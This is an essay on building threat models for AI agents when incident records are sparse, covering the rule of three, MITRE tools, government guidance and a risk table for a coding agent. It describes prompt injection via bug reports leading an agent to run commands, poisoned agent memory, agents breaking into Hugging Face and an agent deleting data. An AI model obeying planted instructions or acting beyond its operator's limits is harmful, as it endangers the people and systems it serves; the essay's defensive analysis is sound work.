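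*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, calls for a catalog of the ways AI agents could attack the infrastructure they run on. The catalog would cover abilities that people don't have, such as coordinating with copies of themselves and running thousands of intelligent probes at once without tiring. Nobody could compile that list from records of human intruders. In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face together, so part of the agenda was no longer speculative.

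A short record is also unreliable because detection is weak. If defenders remove an attack from the threat model because nobody has reported it, they are assuming that somebody would have noticed it.

### What zero events can prove

A simple calculation shows how much reassurance a clean record gives. Suppose 300 firms used the same kind of email agent for a year, and none lost money to a planted instruction. If each firm had a 1% chance of such a loss, the chance that all 300 would avoid one is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A rate above 1% would rarely produce a record this clean, so 1% is roughly the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the yearly rate of loss.

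The same reasoning works for any number of exposures, *n*. If *p* is the chance of an event in each one, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

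A limit of 1% would still allow up to 1,000 victims a year among 100,000 firms. If each loss came to $1 million, the average loss could be as high as $10,000 per firm a year, so 300 clean years don't show whether a $3,000 defense is worth buying. But 1% is only the highest rate that fits the data comfortably. The true rate could be zero, so the consultant shouldn't write "1%" in the threat model as the likelihood of the attack. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make a side effect that nobody has observed look more common than it is.

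The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed every event. *Missing data as data* uses burglary as an example. If 99% of a city's people report that they haven't been burgled, burglary there must be rare, but the same answer from only 10% of them is much less convincing. If firms notice only a fraction *d* of their losses, the limit rises from 3/*n* to about 3/(*n* × *d*).

| Exposures with no known event | Upper limit if firms notice every event | Upper limit if they notice one in ten |
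|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

Nobody knows what fraction of the planted instructions that work on an agent are ever discovered. At small firms that keep few logs, it might be below one in ten.

The exposures also have to be independent, and attacks on software often aren't independent. If all 300 firms bought their agent from one company, a single poisoned update could reach all of them at once. For that attack, a year without an incident at 300 firms is closer to one exposure than to 300. With one exposure, the exact upper limit is 95%, which is too high to be useful.

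Adaptive attackers cause a deeper problem. A fraudster can read about a new method, buy a tool for it and start using it the next day, whereas a drug's side effects don't become more common because somebody has read the trial results. The rate at the 300 firms depended partly on decisions by criminals, who may decide differently next year. Defenses affect the rate too. If the firms escaped because their agents asked before sending files to new addresses, it would be a mistake to remove that check because nothing had happened.

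Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy shows that the rule of three can mislead badly. Visitors came to it from 2,342 internet addresses and none used the credentials planted there, so the rule gives an upper limit of 0.13% on the rate of use. But the researchers hadn't leaked the credentials anywhere that thieves look, so most visitors never had a realistic chance to use them.

The accounting firm can't do this calculation for the attack that worries it most, because nobody has counted how many agents read instructions planted for them. The web scans and case collections contain no confirmed loss from such an instruction, but without that count the firm can't work out a rate. Drug regulators have a similar difficulty with voluntary reports of side effects, and they advise companies not to use reporting rates to estimate how common a side effect is.

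### How MITRE turns incidents into priorities

MITRE uses the term "threat-informed defense" for planning defenses around what attackers are known to do. *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) describes defenders reading their adversaries' playbooks and organizing the defense around them. Attackers can adapt to such a defense, but MITRE has a partial answer, based on a model called the Pyramid of Pain. Learning a new way to move through a network takes more effort than switching to a new internet address, which an attacker can do in minutes. A defense that recognizes the method should therefore stay useful for longer than one that recognizes the address. AI agents may weaken this argument if they make learning new methods nearly as easy as getting new addresses.

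The maturity filter in ATLAS, which Cunningham and Dotter describe, is the simplest of MITRE's tools for agents. It lets defenders choose between emerging and mature threats. A company with one part-time security person might start with the realized techniques, while a bank could reasonably include the demonstrated ones too.

MITRE also plans to introduce a new way of ranking ATT&CK techniques in 2026. A technique's score will depend partly on how often it appears in security companies' public reports and partly on whether defenders can do anything about it. Each organization is supposed to apply the results to its own situation, so there will be no fixed list. Including what defenders can do is sensible, since working on a common attack that nobody can stop is a poor use of their time. However, the frequency figures will have the same gaps as the reports, so techniques that leave little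 evidence will probably score too low.

A ranking treats each technique separately. MITRE's Attack Flow instead represents an attack as a diagram, with each step leading to the next. The compromise of Cline's coding agent could be drawn like this:

1. A stranger files a bug report that contains a hidden instruction (reported, not confirmed).
2. The agent that sorts bug reports obeys it and runs commands (also unconfirmed).
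3. An outsider gets hold of a token for publishing Cline's software.
4. The outsider publishes an altered version.
5. Users' computers install it.

Nx's diagram would start with a flaw in the system that builds its software, and LiteLLM's would start with a compromised security scanner. All three diagrams would then reach the same step, the stolen publishing credential. Protecting that credential would have interrupted three attacks that began in different ways, which is a better reason to protect it than a count of techniques would be. These cases are also better evidence than MITRE's diagrams of OpenClaw, which came entirely from researchers' attacks. But three cases are still very few, and all three were attacks that somebody caught.

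Investigators often can't reconstruct every step of an attack. MITRE's Technique Inference Engine, a machine-learning model, takes the techniques they have found and suggests others that were probably used with them. MITRE planned to add the engine to Attack Flow and update its data with techniques from version 18 of ATT&CK. That update couldn't cover the two prompt-injection entries, which were only added in version 20. A tool that fills gaps using past reports will tend to suggest familiar steps, which helps more with ordinary intrusions than with a new kind of attack.

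### What governments advise

Six security agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States released joint guidance on May 1, 2026 (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), recommends that organizations use OWASP's lists and ATLAS to build realistic threat models for agents. It also cautions that some attacks specific to agents may not be covered, because information about threats to agents is still developing, the existing lists concentrate on language models, and industry reports mostly cover people misusing AI platforms. The guidance illustrates its points with hypothetical scenarios rather than incidents. In one, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments.

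The agencies also recommend STPA-Sec, a method that doesn't need a record of attacks. Analysts begin with the losses an organization can't accept and work back to the decisions and controls that could allow them. The accounting firm might begin with "a client's money goes to the wrong account" and ask which actions by the agent, the owner and the bank would all have to go wrong. One analysis would then cover both a fraudster's invoice and an honest mistake by the agent. But the method takes skill and time, and a small firm would probably manage only a rough version.

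At its most cautious, the guidance advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. If an agent can't cause much loss, its owner doesn't need to know how likely each attack is. This advice would rule out the accounting firm's agent, which can read clients' tax records, and many other useful agents.

Britain's NCSC published interim advice on August 20. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency wants organizations to examine an agent's prompts, tools, networks and the services it can reach, and to choose controls based on what they find. It warns against relying only on the model's built-in safeguards, and suggests counting every key, access grant and logged-in session as part of an agent's "blast radius", the damage that could follow if something goes wrong. The firm's owner could list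 those keys, grants and sessions in an afternoon without knowing anything about attackers.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) addresses agents that cause trouble on their own. It is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, and it advises them to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". That is a strong assumption for official advice, but it looks reasonable three months after the break-in at Hugging Face.

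The same document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, against limits its operator had set. It treats an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, so the event wouldn't count if a planted message made the accountant's agent send out a tax file. It could count if the agent ignored its limits and sent the file by itself. This keeps accidents out of the record of attackers, provided that investigators can tell whether prompt injection caused the action. The document also covers near misses, which could eventually provide some of the information missing from a record of losses.

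NIST (2026) followed on November 9 with a draft of its new taxonomy of attacks on AI, which now focuses on agents. The draft is open for comment until December 18. NIST says it based the draft on an extensive literature review, conversations with experts and its own research, and doesn't mention incident data. This isn't a fault, because a taxonomy should include attacks before they become common, but an attack's presence in the draft shouldn't count as evidence that criminals use it.

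### A coding agent with a cloud token

The company that makes the accounting firm's email agent faces a harder version of the firm's problem. Suppose it has nine employees and uses a coding agent that can change the company's source code, install packages from npm and PyPI, and use a cloud token to update the company's servers. Those servers hold the tokens for 2,000 customers' mailboxes, including the accounting firm's.

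One published threat model, *MATRA* (2026), covers a comparable system, an OpenClaw agent that reads customer support email. It considers a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and an accident. It ranks the malicious customer as the most realistic attacker, because a customer can easily write to the agent and has a clear motive. That is a reasonable judgment about opportunity, but a ranking based on the record would give more weight to thieves who collect credentials from thousands of developers at once and may never have heard of the company. *MATRA* is also useful for including accidents, since its agent acts without anyone confirming each step.

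The joint guidance recommends sorting an agent's actions by possible impact, likelihood and reversibility. The table applies nearly the same criteria to the coding agent's entry points and to one source of loss that can occur without an attacker.

| Entry point or source of loss | Grade of evidence | Possible loss | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned package or update | Realized, with many victims | Every credential within reach, then customers' mailboxes | Highest |
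| Stolen cloud token | Realized | Customers' data and a large computing bill | Highest |
| Instruction in a bug report | Attempted in the wild, and reportedly used against Cline | Commands run with the agent's access | High |
| The agent's own mistake | Realized harm, with no attacker | Deleted code or customer data | High |
| The agent's saved notes and settings | Demonstrated | Control that lasts into later sessions | Medium |
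| Questions that draw out the model's training data | Feasible | Very little | Low |

Poisoned packages rank first because the evidence for them is strong and the possible loss is large. The company can let the agent install only approved tools and versions, and wait a week before taking ordinary updates. It can also have the agent install and test new packages on a computer that holds no cloud token, so that a malicious package would have little to steal.

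The cloud token deserves the same priority, partly because it determines how much damage most of the other attacks could do. The joint guidance recommends replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire when a job is finished. If the agent gets a ten-minute token when a developer approves an update, a thief who finds the token that evening can't use it. Limiting the token to the servers that need the update would reduce the damage from a poisoned package, a planted instruction or a mistake, and from attacks nobody has thought of yet.

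Real attempts to plant instructions in bug reports are well documented, but the account of how Cline's intruder got in remains unconfirmed. The company can protect itself without settling that question. It can have one agent read bug reports and another change the code, keep the cloud token away from the agent that reads the reports, and prevent the two from sharing storage the way Cline's systems did.

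The Replit case shows that an accident can happen to an ordinary user without a skilled attacker. The obvious defense is a backup that the agent can't reach. Requiring a developer's approval before the agent deletes anything from a live server would also help, though developers who see fifty such requests a day may stop reading them.

Under a strict reading of the record, the company would remove the agent's saved notes and settings from its threat model. The closest case is HiddenLayer's demonstration on OpenClaw, which began with a web page, and none of the six compromises worked this way. The company should keep the item anyway, because a single success could affect every later session. The absence of recorded victims is weak reassurance, since the original web page might be long gone by the time anyone investigated.

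The time and money a defense requires also matter. The company can block the agent from changing its own settings and have a developer review any new permanent note, which would take a few minutes a week. If the only defense were a monitoring system that cost a year's salary, a company of nine people could reasonably put it off until somebody reported a real attack.

Extracting training data from the model ranks low mainly because the company rents a model that someone else trained, and its customers' emails weren't in the training data. An attacker who succeeded would learn very little about those customers. The lack of known attacks is a weaker reason, since such attacks may be hard to notice. If the company later trained a model on those emails, this threat would need a much higher rank, even if nobody had yet carried out the attack.
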